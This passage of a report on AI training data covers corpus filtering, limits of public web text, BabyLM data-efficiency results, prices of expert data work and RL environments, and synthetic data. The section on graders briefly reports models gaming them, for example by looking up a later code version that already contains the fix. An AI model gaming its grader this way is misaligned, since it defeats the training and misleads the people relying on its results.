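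Test scores can overstate the benefit of filtering, because developers choose their filters by test results. Wang and colleagues evaluated Ultra-FineWeb on tests that include nine of the ten in OLMES. Filtering raised the average score on those nine from 42.3 to 45.9. Two thirds of this increase came from two sets of school science questions, on which scores rose by 10 to 11 points. The score fell slightly on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description and so comes closest to predicting ordinary text. A corpus can thus have a large compute multiplier for science questions and almost none for other abilities.

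The ranking of corpora can also change with the amount of training. Wang and colleagues report that after 8 billion tokens, a model did better on HellaSwag with FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of the FineWeb corpus, than with unfiltered FineWeb. After 380 billion tokens, unfiltered FineWeb was ahead on HellaSwag and two other tests. Li and colleagues found more stability when they ranked ten curation methods. The results for models with 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those for models with 7 billion, and the correlation was higher for sizes in between. But their smallest runs used twice as much computation as the largest ones in the grid.

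Li and colleagues also found some evidence that curation still helps at a much larger scale. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, performed about as well on average over 53 tests as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much computation. Part of that difference is unrelated to the quality of the text. Meta wanted a small model because it is cheaper to run afterwards, and trained it on about ten times as many tokens as would have made the best use of the computation, which made its performance easier to match with less.

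### The stock of public text

Most of the corpora in the grid are selections from Common Crawl, so better curation draws on a limited supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how large it is. Google's index has about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the median estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl has an estimated 130 trillion of these. The entire web, including social media and private messages, may hold 3,100 trillion, but using private messages would violate people's privacy, and the text is scattered across companies that don't share it.

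Epoch AI then adjusted the figure for quality and repetition. It assumed that 10 to 40 percent of the web's text is good enough to use after duplicates are removed, and that training on this text repeatedly can be as useful as having up to five times as much of it. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets had around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would reach the full stock of 300 trillion in a little under four years. Villalobos and colleagues expect a single training run to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. It could happen about a year earlier if developers train models on more text than is optimal for the computing power used, as Meta did. Researchers still rely on this work, and *Rewriting Scaling Laws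 for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (October 2026) cites it.

Strict filtering could make developers run out of web text sooner. Li and colleagues got their best results by keeping only the top tenth of pages, which is at the bottom of the range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed for the share left after filtering. A tenth of 510 trillion tokens is 51 trillion, about three times what Meta used for Llama 3.

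The supply is much smaller in other languages. Chinese accounts for only 1.3 percent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If its share of tokens is similar, the indexed web has less than 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering. Ultra-FineWeb has 120 billion Chinese tokens, about an eighth of its English total.

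Paying people to write more would be very expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, which is within a factor of ten of the amount in Common Crawl. The 29 billion hours of work would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The researchers expect developers to turn instead to text written by models, other kinds of data and methods that need less text.

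## Models compared with human learners

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a language model reads, so methods that need far less text must be possible. Human learning ability also changes very little from one decade to the next, so it can serve as a fixed benchmark for models from different years.

### The size of the gap

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, roughly estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that frontier models train on close to a million times as much data as a person hears and reads in 18 years. He assumed that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million words over about 105,000 waking hours (16 a day for 18 years). He put the models' training data at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

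The division gives a wider and mostly lower range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times Patel's human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. A ratio of one million would require 200 trillion tokens. The human figure is also uncertain. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2025) cites a count of 2 to 7 million words a year for children, which includes overheard speech but not reading.

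| Human input | Words by age 18 | Ratio to 10 trillion tokens | Ratio to 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words an hour | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 7 million words a year | 126 million | 79,000 | 790,000 |
| 2 million words a year | 36 million | 280,000 | 2.8 million |

A word averages about 1.25 tokens, which lowers every ratio by a fifth. The full range is then about 40,000 to 2 million.

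The gap looks smaller in driving. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience.

### Objections to the comparison

Evolution may have done much of the learning in advance, which would make a newborn more like a pretrained model. Patel objects that the genome is too small to store that much learning. It takes up 3 gigabytes at one byte per base, or less than one gigabyte in a compact code, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution found good settings and training goals for the brain, and that each person learns the rest from experience. He adds that a head start can't explain why models need so much data even after pretraining, since an educated adult can learn a new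 programming language without a hundred professors.

The genome is too small for children to inherit everything a model learns. But the settings they inherit from evolution could still explain why they learn so efficiently, and finding those settings took an enormous amount of trial and error. We therefore know that an efficient method exists, but we don't know how hard it would be to find.

Children also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that this raises their input to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 10 to 100 billion, the gap would shrink to a factor of between 100 and 10,000. He doubts that these tokens explain human intelligence, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but people who are blind or deaf still have their other senses, so we can't conclude that people would learn as quickly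 from text alone.

Perhaps models need more text than people do because they are too small. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse does the work of one parameter, a model would have to grow 20-fold to match the brain. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, that growth would reduce the text needed only about 4.5-fold, and the law's published constants limit the saving from larger models to 8.5-fold. One reader of Patel's essay objected that the law only predicts loss, and that a modest fall in loss could make a model much quicker at learning new tasks. That is possible, but neither Patel nor the reader offers measurements.

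Another reader considered next-word prediction an unfair test because people are much worse at it than language models. The reader preferred to look at in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. For example, a user could give a model a grammar and a word list for a language it has never seen, then ask for a translation. The reader suspected that models need less material than people to do this.

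This comparison is more useful for a developer who already has a model, because an adult also brings years of earlier learning to a new task. But the model needs its earlier learning too. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the parts of a network that in-context learning requires developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least ten times what Patel's 18-year-old has heard and read. What a model learns from a prompt also doesn't carry over to other prompts unless someone stores it or trains the model on it.

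### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge, held every year since 2023, tests how much a model can learn from roughly as many words as a child hears. The organisers took the figure of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, and rounded up to a limit of 100 million. A smaller track allows 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. In 2023, entrants in these tracks had to use the organisers' corpus, more than half of which was speech, such as conversations and film subtitles. Entrants may now build their own corpus within the word limit.

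One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a grammatical detail. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, scored 85 percent after training on 100 million words, while Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 84. Warstadt and colleagues put the best entry about 3 points below people. On a set of language-understanding tasks, ELC-BERT scored 78 and Llama 2 scored 84, even though ELC-BERT was trained on examples of those tasks and Llama 2 was only given some in its prompt.

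ELC-BERT combined several published refinements of the transformer and learned by filling in hidden words, which let it use the text on both sides of a gap. Many other entrants had little success with curriculum learning, which usually means presenting easy text before hard text.

The two tracks allow a rough estimate of the gain in data efficiency. The best of the organisers' baselines, which were standard networks with little tuning, scored 60 overall with 100 million words. ELC-BERT scored 66 with 10 million, a tenth as many.

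GPT-BERT, which learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones, won both text tracks in 2024. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), it scored 86.1 percent on BLiMP, but the best entries of 2023 had already reached 86. Entries that used more computation tended to do better, partly because they went through the text more often. The organisers thought hundreds of passes through the text were implausible for a child and unfair to groups with few chips, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). Since 2025 they have capped total reading, including repeats, at 1 billion words on the larger track and 100 million on the smaller one, which is about ten passes in each case.

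For the 2025 round, the organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the cap as a baseline. With 100 million words, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tests, while the best new entry averaged only 58.4. With 10 million words, the best new entry beat the baseline by 58.3 to 57.3. Its training method hid the words that were hardest for the model to predict. According to the abstract in the conference proceedings, earlier methods were beaten in the 100-million-word track, but the table of results shows that this happened in the 10-million-word track instead.

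The public leaderboards give a partial picture of results in 2026. On the 10-million-word track, the top score on 8 September was 42.25, an average over nine tests, two of which measure how closely a model resembles human readers and learners. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that the organisers' simplest baseline, a GPT-2 network, scored 37.38 in July. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system, built the leading model. The system restated passages in fewer words to make room for other text. Later it hid more of the words near each gap, so that the model had to use information from further back, and this second version scored 0.23 points higher than the first.

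Some abilities have barely appeared at this scale. On a test of everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5, ten leading models scored between 36.1 and 40.7. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) reports the larger track's highest score on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge where guessing gives 50. Its network, which handles relations between words separately from the words' own features, scored 59.5, compared with a best of 58.4 in 2024. The best English BLiMP score on that track was 80.75 on 6 May, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). That is lower than the best scores in 2023 and 2024, but it dates from early in the contest, and the cap applied at the time.

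These results don't show a steady trend. In 2025, GPT-BERT and the best new entry, each trained on 10 million words, both beat a plain GPT-2 network trained on 100 million, which scored 55.4. Specialised methods therefore reduced the text needed by a factor of at least ten, as they had in 2023. The methods may have improved further since then, but the scores don't show that they did. The organisers also changed the tests and the rules between rounds, and the number of participants fell from 31 in 2023 to 15 in 2025. Retraining every past winner under one set of rules, as the organisers did with GPT-BERT, would make the results much easier to compare across years.

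### A gap at one date

Patel's ratio can't show a trend either, because developers keep training models on more text. The BabyLM organisers point out that Chinchilla (2022) was trained on 1.4 trillion words, over 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens has a ratio about 70 times larger, but it isn't 70 times worse at learning, because it can also do far more than Chinchilla could.

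The gap also depends on the ability being tested. ELC-BERT matched Llama 2 on grammar with about 20,000 times less text, so most of Llama 2's text was unnecessary for that test. That result doesn't extend to world knowledge, as the EWoK scores show. Frontier models also cover law, medicine, programming and many other fields, and no one person learns all of this from 200 million words. Researchers could measure a trend by applying Dorner's method to a score that 12-year-olds reach, counting words instead of game steps.

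### Whether automated research could close the gap

Patel doubts that training has become much more data-efficient in recent years. The research group Forethought also considers the record for language models unclear, but it expects a jump in data efficiency. Its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) predicts that AI systems will match people at AI research and then improve AI software very quickly inside data centres. One result would be a learning method at least as data-efficient as a person, which might come from better training, better in-context learning, synthetic data or a new approach.

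Such a method would have been developed on digital tasks, so it would also have to apply to other kinds of work. Forethought argues that learning methods transfer well even though trained networks don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. The transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound.

The opposing argument is that nobody has recorded the practice data for most work. A finished financial model may be available, but the steps an analyst took to build it usually aren't. Patel describes companies that hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules. Trial and error can't fully replace these experts, because a model learns from practice only if it sometimes succeeds. And if only a firm's employees know its procedures, even a perfect learner has to learn them from those employees.

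Forethought accepts that someone must collect this data, but thinks the collection could be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, four months would yield about 300 years of experience. That is a hundred times a three-year apprenticeship, so the learner could be much less efficient than a person and still learn the job. Recording would also add little labour, since these people would be working anyway. Permission is a bigger obstacle, because many firms regard such data as their main advantage over competitors. Forethought expects high payments, exclusive agreements and competition to overcome most refusals, and guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the jump.

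The forecast depends most on the first step, automating AI research with today's methods, which need a lot of data. Forethought acknowledges that a lack of data could significantly delay this step. It also expects the AI systems doing the research to struggle at first with techniques they invent, because they learned current ones from millions of human-written posts and programs that won't exist for new ones. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time the jump takes. A reader of Patel's essay found this kind of plan circular, since it relies on inefficient learners to discover efficient learning. But an inefficient learner can still succeed through an expensive search, so the plan could be slow and costly without being impossible.

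Forethought's forecast would look doubtful if automated researchers worked on the problem at length and the amount of text needed to reach a fixed score fell no faster than before. Qiushi Engine's 0.23-point improvement is small, though it comes from one project with tiny models. It would also weaken the forecast if a method that learned programming from few examples still needed as much data as before to learn unfamiliar accounting software. The opposing view would look doubtful if a model learned an undocumented job by watching one employee for a few weeks. Someone would still have to collect that data, but it would cost about as much as training a new colleague.

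## Paying people for training data

Developers get most of a language model's pretraining text without paying the people who wrote it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to hire people to write that text. The data that developers do buy, mainly for post-training, costs far less in total, but these are prices they actually pay. The work they pay for has shifted from quick labels to tasks that take an expert hours.

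### Writing a training set from scratch

Kandpal and Raffel looked at 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They ignored the subject and quality of the text and priced every word the same way:

cost = words / (30 words a minute × 60 minutes) × $3.85 an hour

Kandpal and Raffel estimate the cost of paying people to write training data by assuming that they type thirty words a minute and earn the median of the legal minimum wages in 167 countries. They chose both numbers to make the estimate too low. Thirty words a minute is a modest typing speed, but it leaves no time for thinking. The estimate comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $2.1 billion per trillion words.

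DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for example, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If each token counts as a word, typing them would take 8.2 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for about four million people, and would cost $31.7 billion. DeepSeek put the cost of computation for the final training run at $5.6 million, so the text would cost about 5,700 times as much as that run, or about 4,500 times as much at 1.25 tokens per word. Kandpal and Raffel give a factor of 6,000.

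Kandpal and Raffel summarise their results for 64 models by saying that paying writers for the training data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, and they put GPT-4 at 300 times. DeepSeek-V3 is far above that range, largely because its training run was cheap. Kandpal and Raffel argue from these figures that developers owe writers compensation, but they also calculate that few developers could afford it. For eight of the ten companies they examined, paying for one training set would cost more than a tenth of annual revenue, and for three it would cost more than a full year's revenue.

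The true cost of writing could be much higher. The formula prices the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing, or 80 cents a word. On the other hand, a developer who had to pay for every word would not commission a copy of the whole web, because filters throw away most web pages before training.

This study can't show whether data is getting cheaper, because it assumes a fixed typing speed and a fixed wage, so every word costs the same in every year. The estimated cost of a training set therefore grows as fast as its word count, which Kandpal and Raffel say has been doubling every eight months. The estimate would not change even if writers became twice as productive. If models needed half as much text for the same ability, it would fall only if developers trained on less text, and so far they have trained on more.

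### From labels to graded tasks

For a long time, paid data work was mostly labelling, as with ImageNet. Chat models created demand for demonstrations and ratings as well. Developers now also buy rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain and assign points to each item. An expert writes the rubric once, and another model can then use it to grade thousands of answers.

The most elaborate product is the reinforcement learning environment. One might consist of a working copy of a spreadsheet program, tasks such as building a table of revenue by region, and a grader that checks the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, explain why such tasks take so much work to make.

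A model learns from a task by comparing its own attempts. If 64 attempts all fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. The people interviewed therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. If the success rate is p, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^64

A model that solves a task 2 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but the chance is only 6 percent if it solves the task 0.1 percent of the time. A lab may discard a task as too easy once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time, so tasks have to be replaced with harder ones as models improve. A task that no model solves may be impossible, so a second expert sometimes has to check it by solving it without seeing the answer.

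The grader needs just as much attention, because models find ways to get a high score without doing the work. In a programming task, for instance, a model may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. One founder said that closing such gaps takes many rounds of checking. A founder of an environment company said that finding experts is less of a problem than managing them and checking their work. A researcher at one of the newer AI labs also found it hard to make sure contractors weren't handing the work to a language model.

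### Prices from 2023 to 2026

Kandpal and Raffel cite hourly rates of about $1 to $50 for data work of all kinds in 2023. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The top rate is eight times what it was in 2023, mostly because labs now hire people whose time was already expensive. Experts make up 30 percent of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

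Prices per task vary even more. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most reinforcement learning tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and rare, very complex programming tasks cost $20,000. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive use of the tasks cost four to five times as much as sharing them with other labs, although they took the same work to make.

The environment itself is a separate expense. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that a copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. One environment can support hundreds of tasks and be reused for several generations of models. Spread over 300 tasks, the Slack copy adds about $1,000 to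 the cost of each task, and the website copy adds about $67.

Professionals in China earn 100 to 500 yuan ($15 to $74) per task on platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance, and a task can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). Buyers pay much more for records of real work. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's actions in a program and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work process.

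However, workers may receive less than the contract price. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors, and the workers at the end received 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. They labelled the first 5 percent carefully and padded the rest. Buyers have responded by training a model with and without each supplier's data and permanently dropping suppliers whose data doesn't improve it.

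| Date | Item | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An hour of data work of any kind | $1–$50 |
| Early 2026 | A reinforcement learning task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Early 2026 | A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Early 2026 | A faithful copy of a complex program | about $300,000 |
| September 2026 | A professional's task in China, paid to the worker | $15–$74 |
| October 2026 | An hour of an attorney's work | $400 |
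| October 2026 | An hour of a software engineer's work | up to $120 |
| November 2026 | A record of a user's actions in China | $150–$440 |
| November 2026 | A complete record of a work process in China | about $1,500 |

No item appears in the table at two dates, so the table can't show a rate of change, but it does allow a rough estimate of how much work goes into a modern example. Mercor, an American company that recruits experts for AI labs, pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarises a report by the news site The Information. If the same share of the price of a $200 to $2,000 task goes to software engineers at $120 an hour, the task takes about 1 to 11 hours of work, compared with 20 to 67 seconds for an ImageNet label.

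Work per example has therefore risen between 60-fold and 2,000-fold. But developers are now buying a different product. An ImageNet label helped a network recognise a dog, while the newer task may help a model repair a large program. The comparison doesn't show whether either product has become cheaper to make.

### Data spending and computing costs

Zhu and Kang (2025), in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, compared total spending on data with spending on computation. They found that the estimated 2024 revenues of data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor added up to 3.1 times the combined computing costs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

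The ratio compares all of the data companies' sales with only part of the labs' computing costs. Zhu and Kang counted the final training run of each model, leaving out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. Labs also use purchased data in those experiments, for testing, and for models they never release.

With a broader measure of computing, the order reverses, and labs spend more on computing than on data. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. Will Depue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that all AI labs together pay outside data suppliers about $7 billion a year. Barber and Denain also expected labs to spend far more on computation than on environments, even though Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

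The size of the data market is uncertain. *Feeding the machine*, a magazine feature, cites investors and insiders who put the labs' spending on data at over $10 billion in 2025, more than Depue's later figure. Zhu and Kang use a figure of $870 million for Scale AI's 2024 revenue, while Kourabi and Patel give more than $1.4 billion.

Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute the growth in data costs largely to Mercor, which was tiny in 2023, and don't expect it to continue. The market as a whole almost certainly grew by much less. Scale AI's 2024 revenue of $870 million and the roughly $1.2 billion that Forbes reported for Surge add up to about $2.1 billion. If that total had grown by a factor of 88, it would have been only $24 million in 2023, when Scale was already a large company.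 Zhu and Kang may have averaged the companies' individual growth factors, which would give a tiny newcomer as much weight as the market leader.

Estimates for two individual models also show data costing far more than computation. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning, and its training computation cost about $500,000. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computation. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of computation. At the same price per sample, its data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much.

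Zhu and Kang note that both ratios would stay above one even if their $100 price were ten times too high. But that price is what they think a person would have charged, and MiniMax didn't say what its samples cost or how many were made by people. As in Kandpal and Raffel's study, the price per item is fixed, so the estimate changes only with the number of items.

### Why spending can grow without dearer data

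Spending on data reveals little about its unit cost, as Mercor's later accounts show. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein) reports that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue, the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion in October 2026. In November, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced an investment round that valued Mercor at $20 billion and reported more than five million experts in its network.

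Revenue growth of this kind is the product of four separate changes:

growth in spending = growth in number of examples × growth in hours per example × growth in hourly pay × growth in the supplier's markup

Of these four factors, only growth in hours per example affects unit cost, which is measured here in human hours. Published figures give the last factor and some idea of the product of the other three. Mercor's average monthly revenue was about 3.4 times higher in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27 percent to 33 percent in the second quarter. If nearly all of those costs are contractors' pay, that pay grew about threefold. It seems unlikely that average hourly pay tripled in such a short time, so most of the growth is probably in hours worked, but nothing published shows whether Mercor's customers got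 more examples or harder ones.

The supplier's markup alone can also change the price considerably. Mercor expects its margin to reach 56 percent by 2030, which would raise the price of a task by about half if wages and hours per task stayed the same. Competition lowers prices, and Kourabi and Patel think this is partly why Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies. OpenAI is building its own data team, which would avoid the suppliers' margin and reduce their sales without reducing the human work.

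Much of the spending also goes to new subjects. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with work that nobody has yet tested the models on. A lab that doubles its data budget to cover twice as many occupations still pays the same amount for each one.

### Why a lab might want expensive tasks

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the price of a task should rise because labs use so much computation on it. Two of them also made the estimates of progress in computer vision above. All three work at Mechanize, which sells reinforcement learning tasks, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to join it, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

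Erdil and colleagues assume that a model attempts each task 64 times in a training run. In August 2025, an attempt at a difficult task produced about 100,000 tokens. The length had been growing fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues expected 500,000 a year later. They valued the computation at $15 per million tokens, which is what customers then paid for the output of xAI's Grok 4:

500,000 tokens × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 attempts = $480

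A lab uses each task in several experiments and training runs. If it uses a task five times, it spends $2,400 on computation for that task. In August 2025, when attempts were shorter, the total was about $480. Erdil and colleagues conclude that a lab spending $2,400 on computation for a task would be foolish to pay only $100 for the task itself, because a poor task wastes the computation. They predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

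How much a lab should pay depends on how much better a task gets when more money goes into it. Suppose that the value of a task grows as d^k, where d is what the lab pays for the task and k is a number between 0 and 1, and that each task also uses computation costing c. The lab gets the most value per dollar by maximising

d^k / (c + d)

and the best price is

d = c · k / (1 − k).

The best price is proportional to the computation, as Erdil and colleagues expect, but its level depends on k:

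| k | Extra value from doubling the price | Best price if computation costs $2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3% | $100 |
| 0.2 | 15% | $600 |
| 0.5 | 41% | $2,400 |

Erdil and colleagues give no measurements that would determine k. If careful work improves a task only slightly, $100 may be the right price. Their figure of $2,400 is also uncertain, because the price that customers pay for tokens includes a profit, which a lab gives up only if it could have sold the computing time. Token prices may also fall while attempts get longer.

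Cheap tasks have worked well in programming. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline that starts from 450,000 code changes proposed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It keeps a change if at least one test fails before the change and every such test passes afterwards. This left 21,336 tasks, each with tests to grade a solution. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 programming tasks taken from GitHub, which would have cost about $25 million at $1,000 each. Programmers had written the repairs and tests for their own purposes, much as people had written the captions that CLIP learned from. Few other professions produce public records of their work that include tests.

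The prices that Barber and Denain collected a few months after Mechanize's forecast were mostly below a few thousand dollars, but many were well above $100. If the argument is right, cheaper computation per token won't make tasks cheaper as long as labs use more computation on each task. Human hours per example would then rise because each example contributes more to training, a possibility that Tucker and colleagues raised.

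### A forecast of $100 billion a year

Depue predicts that labs will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Spending would have to nearly double every year from $7 billion in 2026 to reach that level. He regards the web as a one-time subsidy to developers. They have now used much of its good text, and a lot of what models still lack, such as a company's unwritten procedures, never appeared there. He expects labs to treat data and computation as equally important and to spend a large share of their computing budgets on data.

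Depue also thinks that additional data becomes more valuable as models improve. A system that can do 99 percent of a job still needs a person to do the rest, so it can be worth paying more for data that helps a model do the last 1 percent than for data that helped with an earlier 1 percent. He thinks more data-efficient methods are possible but too unpredictable to plan for, and adds that no method would let a model learn facts that nobody has recorded.

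The forecast is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own reported plans. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* puts the company's training data budget for one year at $500 million, with lower spending expected later. That budget may leave out some of what Depue counts, such as environments. In China, a few large buyers also make up much of the demand. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to Forbes reporting relayed in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

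A reader of Depue's essay doubted that companies would sell records of what gives them an advantage. The reader suggested instead building models that learn on the job inside each company. Labs would then buy less data, although each company's employees would still have to correct the model.

### An hour of robot demonstrations

Robotics data is measured in hours of recorded movement, a more consistent unit than office work has. The unit still varies with the equipment, since an hour of video from a person's head camera lacks the joint positions and forces that a robot records. But an hour of laundry folding recorded with the same equipment contains about as much information in 2026 as it did in 2023.

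The equipment has become much cheaper. ALOHA, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published in 2023, cost less than $20,000. A person moves two small robot arms, and two larger ones copy the movements. The Universal Manipulation Interface, from 2024, uses parts that cost about $370. A person records the movements with a handheld gripper that has a camera attached, without using a robot, and a robot later learns from the video.

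The amount of recorded data has grown even faster. DROID, a public collection from 2024, contains 350 hours, which 50 people recorded over a year. Later that year, the company Physical Intelligence trained its first model on more than 10,000 hours. In November 2025, a competitor, Generalist AI, reported having 270,000 hours and said it was adding 10,000 a week.

Cheaper equipment reduces the total cost only modestly, because wages are the larger part. If each system records 2,000 hours before it wears out, ALOHA's hardware costs up to $10 per recorded hour and the gripper's costs about 20 cents. In 2024, Tesla advertised $25 to $48 an hour for people to record movements in a motion-capture suit. If half of their paid time produced usable recordings, wages would come to $50 to $96 per hour of data.

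An hour of demonstration also takes at least an hour of someone's time. Collectors can reduce the time wasted between attempts, but if half of the paid time is already usable, that can at most halve the labour. Labour per recorded hour therefore can't keep falling exponentially. Further savings would have to come from robots that learn from fewer hours, or from recording people at jobs they would be doing anyway, as Forethought suggests.

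## Replacing human annotators with models

A person needs at least an hour to record an hour of laundry folding, but a language model can write thousands of training examples in that time. Once the process is set up, this synthetic data costs only the computation needed to run the model, which has been getting cheaper quickly. If models could replace annotators entirely, the price of an example would fall at the same rate, which makes synthetic data the best candidate for a Moore's law for data.

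### The first comparisons with human work

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, built a dataset for training models to follow instructions from only 15 human-made examples. Each example consisted of an instruction, an input and an output. They showed OpenAI's text-davinci-002 three examples at a time and had it write a fourth. They sampled the words of the instruction and input with some randomness to get varied tasks, but always took the most probable next word for the output, which favours accuracy. This produced 68,478 examples. The model then rephrased the instructions, which brought the total to 240,670.

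Generating an example with a model cost about 2 cents in the original set and 1 cent in the expanded one. Honovich and colleagues assumed that a human-written example would cost 50 cents, the low end of an earlier estimate. They estimated that the 15 starting examples took about an hour of human labour, which works out to a twentieth of a second per example in the original set. By comparison, an ImageNet label took 20 to 67 seconds.

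Of 200 generated examples that the researchers checked by hand, 56.5 percent were correct. Counting only correct examples, each cost 3.5 cents instead of 2, which made them 14 times cheaper than human work instead of 25 times. But even the flawed examples were useful for training. Honovich and colleagues trained the same model once on 64,000 generated examples and once on 64,000 from a collection made by people. Training on the human examples gave a better score on that collection's own test, 54.0 against 51.9. On a separate test of basic language skills, the model scored 42.0 with the generated examples and 34.6 with the human ones.

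The model that wrote the examples, text-davinci-002, itself depended on human work, because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions partly on examples written by people. When Honovich and colleagues used the original GPT-3 instead, which had no such training, the score of a model trained on 2,000 of its examples fell from 48.7 to 4.1. When GPT-3 wrote only the tasks and text-davinci-002 answered them, the score was 44.2, so the earlier human work mattered mostly for the answers.

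In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli tested whether ChatGPT could replace people who classify text. They gave it the same instructions as workers on Mechanical Turk for sorting tweets and news articles, for instance by topic. They measured accuracy by agreement with research assistants they had trained to label the same texts. On average, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, and it cost less than a third of a cent per label, roughly a thirtieth of the workers' price. A developer who uses a model as an annotator still needs some careful human labels to check its accuracy, although labeling a sample may be enough.

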